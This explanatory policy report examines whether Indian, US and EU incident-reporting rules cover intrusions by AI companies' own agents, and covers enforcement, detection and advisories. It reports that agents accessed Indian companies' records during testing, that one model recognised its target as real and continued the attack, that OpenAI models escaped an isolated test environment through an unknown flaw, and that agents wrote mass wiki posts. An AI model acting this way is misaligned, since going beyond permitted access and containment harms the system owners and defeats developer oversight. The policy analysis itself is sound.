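### Did Indian law require a report?

The victims had not broken the six-hour rule, because they didn't know about the intrusions. If CERT-In passes on a provider's disclosure, the victim has six hours to report the same incident back to CERT-In. The victim's report can add information because the victim holds the logs of its own systems, but those logs may no longer exist if it learns of the intrusion more than 180 days later. From May 2027, the victim will also have to warn the people whose data the agent read, which it can do only if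 someone has told it about the intrusion.

For the provider, the law supports two readings.

On the broad reading, the provider had to report. The Directions apply to service providers and companies, and they list unauthorised access to systems or data as a reportable incident. Their wording does not limit the duty to the reporter's own systems. CERT-In's FAQs extend the duty to any organisation that notices an incident and to foreign companies serving Indian users, which would include any large AI company. Section 75 of the Information Technology Act also extends the Act to offences committed abroad that involve a computer in India.

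The provider's six hours to report would then start when a reviewer recognised that an agent had entered a real system in India. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI acted fast enough elsewhere to have met that deadline. Anthropic identified its three incidents on a Friday and told the organisations on the Monday, while OpenAI took about four weeks to tell Australia.

On the narrow reading, only organisations that suffer an incident must report it. The 2013 Rules, which the Directions build on, refer to those "affected by" incidents, and CERT-In asks on its form how important the affected system is to the reporter's organisation. An AI company is not serving anybody in India by running an internal test, even if it has millions of Indian customers. The list's entry on AI covers attacks on AI systems, not attacks by them. Disobeying the Directions is also a crime, and courts usually resolve real doubt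 about a criminal duty in favour of the accused.

CERT-In also called the disclosures voluntary, which supports the narrow reading, although the word may mean only that nobody had asked for them. If the agency had believed the providers were legally required to report within six hours, it would have had good reason to say so in an advisory that other AI companies were certain to read.

The broad reading fits the text of the Directions better, though the narrow one seems closer to how CERT-In has behaved. CERT-In's AI audit guidelines of 4 November, however, support the broad reading. Business Standard reports that they require government and private organisations to report "all AI-related security incidents" within six hours, which would naturally include an intrusion by a company's own agent. Hindustan Times noted that the guidelines cite no legal basis, so they are at most evidence of how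 CERT-In now interprets the Directions.

CERT-In could remove most of the doubt by adding one answer to its FAQs. It could give the duty a firmer legal basis by issuing a new direction that adds intrusions by a company's own AI agent to the list of reportable incidents, because a direction would be binding.

### What the laws on AI developers cover

California was the first American state to make developers of frontier AI report incidents. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. A developer has 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident threatens imminent death or serious injury, it must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. As enacted, the law covers four situations:

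- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or steals them, and death or injury results.
- A catastrophic risk causes harm. The law reserves this term for single events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.
- The developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such behaviour don't count.

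An agent that reads an Indian company's customer records meets none of the first three conditions. It could meet the fourth if it had hidden its actions from the developer, but CERT-In does not describe any such concealment. The Hugging Face case comes closer to meeting the fourth, because OpenAI's models used a previously unknown flaw to break out of an isolated test environment. But exploiting that flaw is not obviously the same as deceiving the developer.

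New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours and sends reports to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have suited the Indian cases better because it covered a model that acted autonomously without a user's request, if this was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The governor then negotiated amendments, and the final law largely adopts California's definition.

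The EU AI Act applies a similar test of harm. Companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", in practice the most capable ones, must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay", and to national authorities where appropriate. An incident is serious if it leads to one of these outcomes:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
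- serious harm to property or the environment
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights

The last item could cover an agent that read personal data in breach of the EU's data protection law. That law would seldom apply to an Indian retailer's files, so an intrusion there might not be reportable even if the same intrusion at a German retailer would be.

The EU's code of practice for these companies, published in July 2025, goes further. Its signatories, including OpenAI and Anthropic, promise a first report within five days of learning that their model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, a category that includes cyberattacks. An agent's intrusion into a company's database is arguably a cyberattack wherever the company is. The provider still has to decide whether the breach was serious, and the code sets no threshold for how many records an agent must read before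 it counts as serious.

Providers could also point to the Act's exclusion for research, testing and development before a model's release. This could matter for one of Anthropic's three incidents, which involved an internal research model. But the exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and the Commission's guidance treats the life of a systemic-risk model as beginning with its main training run. A provider whose model reached real systems by mistake could argue that it never meant to test in real-world conditions, but that defence would be awkward, since reaching real systems is what makes the incident serious.

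| Rule | Would reading a company's private records count? | Who hears first | Deadline | Must the provider tell the victim? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Very unlikely | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | No |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Very unlikely | Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | No |
| EU AI Act | Perhaps, if it breaches EU data protection law | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | Without undue delay | No |
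| EU code of practice | Yes, if it is a serious cybersecurity breach | Same as under the Act | 5 days | No |
| India's Directions, on the broad reading | Yes | CERT-In | 6 hours | No |

None of the American or European rules requires anyone to tell a national CERT in another part of the world. California's office may pass reports to the governor, the legislature, the federal government and other state agencies, but the law makes no arrangement for passing them to foreign agencies. If an agent run by a Californian company read the records of a clinic in Chennai, the company could comply fully with the EU code by reporting to Brussels within five days, even if nobody told CERT-In and the clinic kept using the exposed password.

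Developers' published safety frameworks could partly make up for this. SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, with a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. CIO Dive reports that OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework in response to SB 53 and the EU code, and that it covers incident response. If a developer promised in its framework to notify victims, California's attorney general could probably enforce that promise even though the state didn't require the developer to make it.

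### Proposals for filling the gap

The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* reports that OpenAI's agents wrote about 18,000 posts on a dormant German-language wiki. The company later said it was "past time" to define standards for disclosing unexpected behaviour by its systems. It had treated the wiki incident as misalignment, meaning that the model behaved in ways its developer did not intend, but had handled the one at Hugging Face as a conventional security incident. The wiki incident did not fit cleanly into either of the EU code's categories, security breaches and serious harm.

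A standard written by OpenAI could take effect quickly and cover cases that legislators didn't foresee. But OpenAI would still decide when its own agents had done something worth disclosing, and other developers would not have to adopt the standard.

In the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November 2026, governments and companies promised to share alerts about serious incidents. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, November 2026) reports that six countries and ten companies signed it, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The signatories set no deadlines, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

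The Paris Call could help most with incidents that affect several AI companies. If one company finds that a popular test environment has an unintended connection to the internet, an alert lets the others check theirs within a day. The Call would do less for victims, because an agent can reach a computer in any country and alerts that circulate among six governments would not reach most countries where victims might be. Without a shared definition of "serious", a company could also leave out cases like the Indian ones, where agents read data but broke nothing.

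Cooperation between India and the United States would reach more developers, since many of the leading ones are American. *What AI Agent Attacks Mean for India's Cyberspace* (Goswamy, 2026), an analysis for the American think tank CSIS, calls the response to the advisory an early test of whether the two governments can manage frontier AI risk together. They could agree, for instance, that CISA will pass any report about an Indian system to CERT-In within hours. A report sent directly from the developer to CERT-In would be faster still.

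The Hindu has called on CERT-In to name the companies responsible and on the IT ministry to investigate. Naming them would let Indian customers ask their AI suppliers what happened. It would also punish the companies that came forward, while any that kept quiet about similar incidents would escape attention.

### Would compulsion make companies less candid?

Anthropic's post describes how each model reasoned and discloses that one of them recognised the target as real and continued the attack. Other developers can learn from these details, but a company would be unlikely to put them on a compulsory form. If the same facts could lead to a fine, its lawyers would have good reason to cut the account down to what the law required.

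Indian law already gives AI companies some reason not to report these incidents. Section 43 of the Information Technology Act lets a computer's owner claim compensation from a person who accesses it without permission, and the owner doesn't have to prove dishonest intent. It is untested whether a company "accesses" a computer when its agent does so against instructions, but a company that reports such an incident gives a possible claimant much of the evidence.

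This worry does not settle the matter, because voluntary disclosure has a weak record. Anthropic's review and OpenAI's discovery of the Australian cases both happened because Hugging Face caught an intruder. If Hugging Face had failed to notice, as the other victims did, the two companies might not have looked when they did. OpenAI also delayed for four weeks even though it had no duty to report and was free to disclose however it liked.

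Aviation regulators encourage candour while keeping some reports mandatory. American pilots who report an unintentional violation within ten days to a confidential system run by NASA can generally avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator. The protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes, and aircraft operators must still report accidents. Congress used a related idea in CIRCIA, under which the reports companies must file can't be used as evidence in court. A rule for AI developers could likewise require a short factual notice and protect the longer technical account from use in lawsuits. The victim would still need enough facts to claim for its losses.

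The reporting duty also needs a threshold. AI agents open a huge number of web pages, and no agency wants a report about each unnecessary visit. A rule could apply whenever an agent reads non-public data or changes a system without permission, even if no one suffers measurable harm. Under that test, OpenAI would have had to report the Medicare case and probably the wiki posts. It would not have had to report its agents' copying of public data from the US Securities and Exchange Commission or their failed attempt to get into the US Department of Education's website, both of which Smalley and Greig describe. Failed attempts could go into a periodic summary, since they show how often containment breaks down.

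The provider should first tell the system's owner and a national CERT, both at the same time. The owner needs to know because only the owner can change the exposed password. The CERT should know partly because providers cannot always find the right person to contact. Anthropic was still trying to reach one of the three affected organisations when it published its account. CERT-In has a register of contacts, so it could probably reach an Indian victim sooner than a company in San Francisco.

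If a reporting duty starts when a company discovers an incident, the company can avoid it by not looking. Anthropic had run security tests for well over a year before it checked them for unintended internet access. A law that punished late reports but did not require developers to check their agents' activity would make such a review legally riskier than doing nothing. The law would therefore also need to require developers to monitor agents that might reach the internet and to keep the records. OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have detected the Australian activity and alerted staff for urgent review. CERT-In asks developers to block outside connections from research environments by default, which would prevent many of these intrusions.

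## Why are the rules hard to enforce?

Every reporting rule depends on victims noticing an intrusion and telling an authority, which has few other ways to find out. AI developers and other companies can therefore escape a reporting duty by not looking for intrusions. An agency that learns of a missing report needs staff to pursue it, and some of the companies involved are abroad. Published penalties for late reporting are uncommon, and none appears to come from CERT-In.

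### Intrusions that nobody notices

Almost half of the victims in Mandiant's 2025 investigations learned of the intrusion from somebody else, according to the firm's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026).

| Who first raised the alarm | All cases | Ransomware cases |
|---|---|---|
| The victim | 52% | 41% |
| An outside body | 34% | 15% |
| The attacker | 14% | 44% |

Ransomware victims nearly always know they have something to report, because the attackers reveal themselves to demand payment. Spies try to stay hidden, so their intrusions take longer to discover. Mandiant found that intruders had been inside for a median of 122 days before discovery in espionage cases, compared with 14 days overall, up from 11 in 2024. According to a summary of the findings on longform.social, the overall median was 25 days when an outsider raised the alarm and nine when the victim did.

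India's six-hour reporting deadline starts only when a company notices a break-in, so a report can reach CERT-In almost a month after the break-in and still be on time. It can also be impossible to tell when the company should have noticed, because the logs may no longer exist. Attackers who used a hidden entry tool called BRICKSTORM stayed in networks for an average of 393 days, more than twice as long as CERT-In requires companies to keep logs.

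Mandiant's clients can afford expert investigators, so smaller firms probably detect fewer intrusions. But a company that removes an intruder within an hour has little reason to call Mandiant. None of the Indian organisations that AI agents entered in 2026 noticed the intrusions.

Detection is improving. The share of victims who found the intrusion themselves rose from 43% to 52% in a year. Agencies can also alert victims, as CERT-In does through the Cyber Swachhta Kendra, a centre that looks for infected devices and notifies their owners. The Press Information Bureau reports that 1,427 organisations had joined by December 2025, or roughly one for every thousand active companies in India. These alerts also make enforcement easier, because CERT-In then knows when the company's six hours to report began and can check whether a report followed.

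### Intrusions that victims keep to themselves

In January 2023 the FBI announced that it had spent seven months inside the computer network of Hive, a ransomware gang. The FBI could see who the victims were, and its director said only about 20% of them had contacted law enforcement. This is unusually good evidence of under-reporting, because most estimates rely on victims to admit in a survey that they didn't report an attack. But it covers only one gang, and many of the gang's victims had no legal duty to report.

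British businesses are only slightly more forthcoming. The *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026*, commissioned by Britain's technology and interior ministries, found that 40% of businesses reported their most disruptive breach to anyone outside the company, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. The previous year's share was just under 40%, according to Slaughter and May's *Government publishes the 2025 Cyber Security Breaches Survey* (2025).

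According to DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026 technical report*, the survey used a random sample of 2,112 businesses, but only those that had suffered a breach could answer this question. The 60% that did not report a breach outside the business were not all breaking a rule, because many of the breaches were phishing attempts that no law required anyone to report. The 40% that did report one may include businesses that told only a bank or an IT supplier, so the share that told a public authority was probably lower.

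ThePrint's *Cyber fraud on the rise* (2026) reports that India's CERT-In believes unreported cases are probably double the reported ones, which would mean CERT-In hears of a third of all cases. ThePrint gives no basis for the estimate, and CERT-In's totals include many events it detected without a victim's report.

Companies have reasons to stay silent. A report can lead to a fine for weak security, help customers who sue, or leak to the press. In an invented example, a breach would cost a retailer 50 million rupees in lost business if it became public, and reporting it makes that 10 percentage points more likely. The expected cost of reporting is then 5 million rupees. The maximum fine for hiding the breach from CERT-In is 10 million rupees, so if one hidden breach in a hundred led to that fine, silence would cost an average of 100,000 rupees. CERT-In would have to impose the maximum fine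 in more than half of such cases for reporting to be cheaper. This comparison leaves out the possible prison sentence and the value of CERT-In's help, which both favour reporting.

Legislators have tried to make reporting less risky:

- **European Union.** Under NIS2, notifying an incident does not in itself increase a company's liability.
- **Australia.** Since late 2024, ASD may share what a victim tells it only for limited purposes, which exclude most civil and regulatory action against the victim.
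- **United States.** Once CIRCIA's reporting rule is in force, regulators generally may not base enforcement solely on a report to CISA, and the public cannot obtain these reports through freedom of information requests.

These protections cover only the report, so a customer whose data leaked can still sue the company over the leak, and a regulator can use its own powers to demand the same facts.

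There is little evidence on whether legal protection increases reporting. A 2015 US law protects companies from lawsuits when they share technical signs of an attack with the government. Even so, the number of signs shared through CISA's automated system fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022, according to the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general. Much of the fall occurred because one federal agency stopped contributing, for reasons unrelated to lawsuits. But the number of participants also fell by more than half, so legal protection was not enough to keep many of them.

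Regulators can reward companies for seeking government help by reducing their fines. In 2025 Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), fined Advanced Computer Software Group £3.07 million after a ransomware attack disrupted health services. The ICO had first proposed £6.09 million, and it cited the company's cooperation with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) as one reason for the reduction. This is only one case, but lawyers for other companies can weigh the reduction against the risks of asking for help.

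India has relied more on secrecy. The Central Information Commission's *Ganesh Arvind Kumble vs Ministry Of Electronics & Information* (2026) confirms that the government exempted CERT-In from the Right to Information Act in November 2023, except for allegations of corruption or human rights violations. Journalists and competitors therefore cannot use the Act to obtain a victim's report or to find out how often CERT-In punishes anyone.

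### Penalties on record

The best figures on compliance in India date from just before the exemption. MediaNama's *No details on how many entities have complied with CERT-In's cybersecurity directions* (2023) reports CERT-In's answers to an information request in March 2023. The agency had generally not asked organisations whether they were complying. Only 15 organisations had reported an incident within six hours.

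No published count shows how many organisations broke India's six-hour reporting rule, either by reporting late or by not reporting when they should have. *Only 15 entities have complied with India's new 6-hour reporting rules* (Dissent, 2023) goes too far in its headline, because an organisation that had no incident complied without reporting anything. CERT-In's figures on contact persons are clearer evidence of non-compliance. The Directions require organisations to register a contact person whether or not they have been attacked, and this is the easiest requirement to meet. By the end of January 2023, 1,227 organisations had registered or updated one. India had more than 1.4 million active companies, so this was fewer than one in a thousand.

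A second request covered notices, blocked services and legal proceedings under the direction that requires companies to give CERT-In information and assistance on demand. According to *Anushka Jain vs Deptt Of Information Technology* (Samariya, 2024), CERT-In replied in April 2023 that it had sent notices only to VPN companies. It did not say how many notices or proceedings there had been, and said that most of the request concerned third parties. Samariya, India's chief information commissioner, found the reply sufficient.

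Ministers have told Parliament little more. In an undated answer published by the Parliament of India, the government said that companies that fail to report receive "appropriate notices". The answer refers to reporting within a "reasonable time", so it probably predates the six-hour rule. The law firm Argus Partners points out that the 2013 Rules set no penalty of their own for failing to report. Business Insider India reports that the government took no action against telecom companies over seven data breaches in two financial years because nobody had established the cause. That decision was about who was responsible for the breaches, not when they were reported.

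No published judgment or parliamentary answer appears to record a conviction under section 70B for a late or missing report. There may have been some, since lower court records are hard to search and CERT-In no longer has to answer information requests, but penalties that other companies don't hear about cannot deter them.

Other authorities, including India's central bank, have published fines for late reporting.

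| Authority | Company | Failure | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve Bank of India, 2017 | Yes Bank | Late report of a security incident involving its cash machines, and misclassified loans | 60 million rupees for both |
| Ireland's Data Protection Commission, 2020 | Twitter | Late report and poor records of a data breach | €450,000 |
| Dutch Data Protection Authority, 2021 | Booking.com | Report 22 days late | €475,000 |
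| US Securities and Exchange Commission, 2024 | Intercontinental Exchange, owner of the New York Stock Exchange | Did not tell the Commission immediately about an intrusion | $10 million |
| South Korea's privacy regulator, 2025 | SK Telecom | Late notice to customers | 9.6 million won |

All five are financial or privacy regulators, which already inspect companies and punish them for other failings. Most of the amounts are small for companies of this size. SK Telecom's regulator penalized it the equivalent of about US$7,000 for late notice, but fined it 134.8 billion won, roughly 14,000 times as much, mainly for poor security. A company in that position could lose far more from what a report reveals than from sending it late.

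Britain has also issued few fines. Linklaters' *Does a failure to enforce cyber security laws matter?* counts three ICO fines under data protection law between 2021 and 2024, totalling about £4.5 million, compared with three totalling almost £40 million in 2020. No published fine under the separate 2018 Regulations for essential services appears to have been for reporting an incident late.

A few severe cases might deter more than many small fines. In 2022 an American jury convicted Joe Sullivan, Uber's former security chief, of obstructing a federal investigation and concealing a crime after he hid a breach that affected 57 million people. He received three years' probation. His conviction gave security officers a personal reason not to hide a breach. But he had deceived investigators who were already examining the company, which is much easier to prosecute than a missed reporting deadline.

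### Millions of incidents and hundreds of posts

CERT-In recorded 1.39 million incidents in 2022 and 2.04 million in 2024, according to the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *Cybersecurity Incidents* (2025). TelecomLive's *Cyber security incidents more than doubled since 2021* (2026) gives a 2025 total of 2,944,248, citing home ministry figures. But in July 2026 the government told Parliament that the 2025 total was about 2.43 million, and also gave lower figures for 2023 and 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *24.38 lakh cyber security incidents reported in 2025* (2026). The government does not appear to have explained the difference of half a million between the two 2025 totals.

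Only 36 of the 1,158,208 incidents in 2020 were reported data breaches, according to the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (2021). The rest must include a huge number of minor events, many of which CERT-In's own systems detected. Britain's NCSC, which counts very differently, said it dealt with 429 incidents that needed its support in the year to August 2025, 204 of them nationally significant.

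CERT-In's funding has still not kept pace with the number of incidents it records. The parliamentary Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology published the agency's budgets in March 2026. CERT-In spent 2.55 billion rupees in the financial year 2024–25, or about 1,250 rupees for each incident it recorded in 2024. Its revised budget for 2025–26 was 2.77 billion rupees, or about 940 rupees (US$9) for each incident in 2025. For 2026–27 it asked for 3.3 billion rupees and initially got 2.69 billion.

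CERT-In spent 83% of its revised 2025–26 budget in the first nine months of the financial year, which was faster than planned. ThePrint describes the fall to 83% as slippage, but the figure doesn't cover the full year. The shortage of staff is more serious. The ministry told the committee that CERT-In was in "urgent need" of staff, and that the government had approved 192 technical posts and 22 others but not yet filled them. If all 214 recruits only handled incidents, each would have almost 14,000 a year.

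The ministry had made the same complaint a year earlier. Agrawal (2025), in *Cert-In short of staff to help curb ransomware*, reports that the staff shortage was already affecting how CERT-In helped ransomware victims. At the end of 2025, the ministry was still setting up the Data Protection Board, which had spent none of its budget. The Board is due to start receiving breach reports in May 2027.

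CISA's workforce shrank from roughly 3,400 people to 2,400 during 2025 as the Trump administration cut federal jobs. The agency must now prepare for the large number of reports it expects under CIRCIA with far fewer people than it had when it drafted the reporting rule.

Training reaches more organisations than investigation can, but still only a small share. In June and July 2026, CERT-In held ten exercises on attacks driven by frontier AI, with 1,470 participants from 345 organisations, according to ANI's *India fortifies cyber defences against AI-driven threats, says MoS Jitin Prasada* (2026). That is about one organisation for every 4,000 active companies. The small share matters somewhat less because the participants came from sectors such as power, telecom, banking and health, where one failure can affect millions of people.

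Automation also helps short-staffed agencies. CERT-In uses AI to find malicious websites, and software can send most alerts without anyone reading them. But only an investigator can establish that a company knew about an intrusion on Monday and didn't report it until Thursday. Even a short-staffed agency could take on a few such cases a year, so the staff shortage explains slow help to victims better than it explains why no prosecutions have been published.

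### One incident, several authorities

India divides its cybersecurity work among agencies under the prime minister's office and the home, defence and IT ministries, among others (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Reporting duties are similarly divided. Since November 2024, telecom-specific rules have required companies to report incidents to the central government within six hours (Agrawal, 2024, *Report cybersecurity cases within 6 hrs*). A telecom company that also runs a payment service may have to file three reports within the same six hours, because CERT-In and the Reserve Bank each require one too.

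From May 2027, a company hit by ransomware in India may have to send a fourth report, to the Data Protection Board. Free Press Journal's *India's DPDP Rules Put Ransomware Attacks Under The Scanner* (2026) cites a warning from K7, a security vendor, that this could apply even if the attackers locked the data without stealing any. The law firm Khaitan & Co adds that the company may also need to contact the police and send any notices its contracts require.

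In its draft of the CIRCIA rule, CISA estimated that the cost to industry would be about $1.4 billion for some 210,000 reports, or nearly $6,700 per report, including the time companies would spend studying the rule and storing records. A second report on the same incident should cost less than the first, but someone still has to check it against a different definition.

Overlapping reporting duties make enforcement harder when each authority assumes that another is handling the case. A company that told the Reserve Bank but forgot CERT-In can also plausibly claim that it acted in good faith. But having several recipients can make concealment riskier if they share the reports they receive. If a payment company reports an intrusion to the Reserve Bank but not to CERT-In, the two could discover the omission by checking with each other.

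The EU's proposed portal and CIRCIA's data-sharing agreements would let one report serve several authorities. In 2025 the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, took the less ambitious step of publishing a common reporting format. Banks can describe an incident in the same fields for every regulator that adopts the format, but each regulator keeps its own deadline. India could go further with little difficulty, because CERT-In, the telecom department and the Reserve Bank's payment rules already share a six-hour reporting deadline.

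### Companies beyond the border

India's reporting duty extends to incidents outside the country, according to Linklaters' *New and onerous cyber security framework and breach reporting obligations*. But punishing a company with no office or staff in India would be hard. India's extradition treaty with the United States covers only offences punishable by more than one year in prison in both countries. Disobeying CERT-In carries a maximum of one year, so India could not use the treaty to bring an American executive to trial for failing to report an incident.

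CERT-In can ask its foreign counterparts for help, and the government told Parliament that it does so when an incident involves systems abroad. This works for shutting down a server that attackers are using, but a foreign agency has much less reason to help India punish a company in its own country for missing an Indian deadline.

India has more influence over companies that want Indian customers. Around the start of 2025, Apple and Google removed several VPN apps from their Indian app stores after a demand from a unit of the home ministry. The government could put pressure on two companies with large businesses in India instead of prosecuting the apps' foreign makers. Such pressure works best against companies that would lose a lot by leaving. The VPN companies that moved their servers out in 2022 kept their Indian customers, but a cloud or AI company with Indian offices and government contracts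 would lose more if it left.

### Helping victims and punishing them

CERT-In advises victims but can also seek their prosecution. After a report, it may request logs and other forensic data, according to Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2025* (2025). These records can show how the attacker got in, but also that the company left the flaw unpatched for a year, or that an analyst saw the intruder two weeks before anyone reported it. A careful lawyer will want to read them before CERT-In does, which delays the agency's help.

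| Country | Who helps the victim | Who enforces the reporting rule | Protection for the victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | CERT-In | CERT-In, by filing a complaint in court | Confidentiality rule with broad exceptions |
| Singapore | Cyber Security Agency | The agency's head, as Commissioner of Cybersecurity | Duty limited to designated critical systems |
| Germany | Federal Office for Information Security | Mainly the same office | NIS2's rule that notifying doesn't increase liability |
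| United Kingdom | NCSC | Sector regulators | NCSC asks for consent before telling the ICO |
| Australia | ASD | Department of Home Affairs | Limits on how others may use what ASD learns |

The UK government's *Second Post Implementation Review of the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018* says that sector authorities enforce the Regulations and the NCSC gives those authorities technical support. The ICO, which oversees digital services, can demand information from a company, inspect it and fine it. A victim can therefore speak more freely to the NCSC than to its regulator. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would have companies send formal reports to both at once, but anything a company later tells the NCSC's engineers could still stay with the NCSC.

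Combining the roles in one agency has advantages. People who can read a server's logs are scarce, and a country may not have enough of them for two agencies. Without such staff, a regulator may be unable to tell whether a company was careless or just unlucky. Combining the roles also means that a victim of a fast attack needs to call only one agency.

Neither arrangement has clearly produced more reports. Britain separates the roles, and most businesses there don't report breaches to anyone outside the company. India combines them, and by early 2023 it had recorded 15 entities that reported on time. These figures are not comparable because the British survey covers every kind of breach, while the Indian count covers only reports that met the deadline.

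India could keep one agency and still reduce the conflict. CERT-In already promises to seek penalties only for deliberate non-compliance, but that promise has no legal force. A new direction could commit the agency not to use a victim's first report as evidence against them. The Reserve Bank and other regulators could then punish late reports in their own sectors, as the Reserve Bank did with Yes Bank. CERT-In would still need its power to prosecute companies that have no regulator and deliberately hide an attack.

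## Have advisories and reporting rules reduced harm?

Nobody appears to have measured whether the advisories of 2026 prevented any attacks. AI-driven attacks became more common a few months after the first warnings, but more of them might have succeeded without the warnings. Experiments from before 2025 found that owners of vulnerable systems often fix them when contacted directly, though a small study from November 2026 found no such effect. The evidence on mandatory reporting is mostly counts of reports, plus a few cases in which one victim's report helped others.

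### The attacks of autumn 2026

Until late September, observers had seen record numbers of patches but no comparable rise in attacks. Within weeks, agencies were describing such a rise. CERT-In's advisory of 15 October, which also covered intrusions by AI companies' own models, reported a campaign in which criminals seeking money used open-source AI agent tools against Indian organisations. CERT-In found that these tools had cut the time between entry and final damage from days to a few hours. Some victims did not fully repair their systems, and the attackers returned within days on a larger scale.

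The repeat attacks give victims a reason to report even after the damage is done, because CERT-In could help them find the remaining ways in before the attackers return. The attacks also support CISA's rule that agencies must look for intruders as well as install the patch. To show that a complete cleanup prevents a second attack, CERT-In would also need to count the victims that cleaned up completely and were attacked again.

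In Britain, the NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, published on 24 November, warned organisations about the same kind of tool. The agency had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The agency attributed the rise largely to freely available hacking tools combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. It also found the attacks "noisy", meaning easy for defenders to detect, at least until toolmakers put more effort into stealth.

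Victims are more likely to notice and report a noisy attack than a quiet one, so that noise may cause the NCSC's incident reports to overstate how much the total number of intrusions has grown. The agency gave no figures that would allow a correction.

The European Commission was one of the victims. Xinhua's *European Commission confirms AI-assisted cyberattack in October* (2026) reports that the Commission detected the attack on 22 October, confirmed it four days later and took several applications offline. Martin's *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool* (2026) adds that personnel systems, including payroll and medical reimbursements, were reportedly down for more than ten days. Some of that disruption came from the Commission's own precautions, so it is a poor measure of what the attackers achieved.

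The Commission had found no evidence of a data breach affecting its staff as a whole and knew of no ransom demand. It spoke publicly about the attack only on 19 November, after press reports. *European Union hit by 'AI-generated' cyber attack* (Cameron, 2026) reports that the Commission's spokesman called it an "AI-generated cybercampaign". It is unclear from that description how much of the work AI did.

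Japan's figures allow a rough comparison with earlier years. *Japan warns for increased vigilance against rising cyberattacks* (Kageyama, 2026) cites a count by the newspaper Yomiuri and the security company Trend Micro that had passed 500 cases by early October, compared with 473 in all of 2025 and 503 in 2024. At that pace, 2026 would end with about 650 cases, more than a third above 2025. The victims included the convenience-store chain Lawson and the brokerage Daiwa Securities, and an attack on the car-sharing service Times Car exposed about 6.6 million member accounts.

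Counting cases can exaggerate the number of separate attacks. In *Japan has declared a national cyber emergency*, Pritchard (2026) reports that ransomware at the cloud company IDC Frontier was linked to leaks at the railway operator JR East and several public bodies, so the count could include one intrusion several times. Officials also spoke of AI in general terms, so their statements don't establish that attackers used it in any particular case.

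The government's warning of 9 October repeated basic advice on updates and passwords. Four weeks later it announced an emergency package worth 10 billion yen (US$63 million). According to ABC News' *Japan announces emergency cybersecurity package following a wave of attacks* (2026), the package includes:

- a "cyber rescue team" of public and private experts to give companies initial help after an attack
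- a separate team to strengthen the defences of vulnerable companies
- an expert group at the economy ministry that will use AI to find weaknesses and counter attackers
- more capacity to enter attackers' servers pre-emptively, which became legal in October

Unlike the October warning, the package gives companies direct help. Four weeks is too short a time for most organisations to replace an old system or hire anyone, so the package isn't evidence that the warning had failed.

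### Familiar weaknesses

CERT-In calls the root weaknesses in all the recent AI agent incidents "conventional". The NCSC also found none of them new and believes that standard good practice could have prevented nearly all of the incidents it has seen. This supports the advisories' content, because they recommend fixing the kinds of weaknesses the attackers used.

It also suggests that many organisations had not followed the advice, or at least not on all their systems. A company can lose its data through a single unprotected server. The NCSC gives the example of a forgotten key, a digital credential left where an outsider can find it, which AI can now locate in minutes. A victim with one such key may have ignored the advisories or followed them almost completely. It may also have known about the problem but lacked the staff to fix it between April and October.

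Neither point measures the effect of the advisories, because both are based only on victims. Suppose 100 of 1,000 firms suffer a break-in in one year, and 90 of those 100 had no MFA. The table shows how much the conclusion depends on the other 900 firms. All the figures are invented.

| | If 600 firms lacked MFA | If 900 firms lacked MFA |
|---|---|---|
| Break-ins among firms without MFA | 90 of 600 (15%) | 90 of 900 (10%) |
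| Break-ins among firms with MFA | 10 of 400 (2.5%) | 10 of 100 (10%) |
| Apparent benefit of MFA | Risk is six times lower | None |

An agency that investigates only the 100 victims sees the same thing in both columns. Other evidence gives good reason to think MFA works. For example, compromised accounts fell after Google turned it on for its users. But that evidence came from comparing protected accounts with unprotected ones, which an agency cannot do with data on victims alone.

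The advisory's effect also depends on how many firms adopted MFA because of it. Suppose the first column is right and the advisory persuaded 20 of the 600 firms to turn MFA on. Each would cut its risk by 12.5 percentage points, so the advisory would prevent two or three break-ins a year. That would be a good return on a document that cost little to write, but it would not be noticeable in national statistics, where the number of break-ins can change by far more for unrelated reasons.

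No agency appears to have published how many organisations read its frontier AI advisory, or how many changed anything afterwards. The best available data on how organisations behave are Verizon's and Qualys's patching figures, which stop at the end of 2025.

### Experiments with warnings

Researchers have much better evidence on *notifications*, in which somebody tells the owner of a particular vulnerable system what is wrong with it. In a typical experiment, they scan the internet for a flaw, contact some of the owners, leave a comparison group alone and scan again later. *Best Practices for Notification Studies for Security and Privacy Issues* (2021) explains that researchers began contacting owners individually because many failed to secure their systems even after a flaw was widely known. A general advisory reaches far more recipients than a notification but probably has less effect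 on each one.

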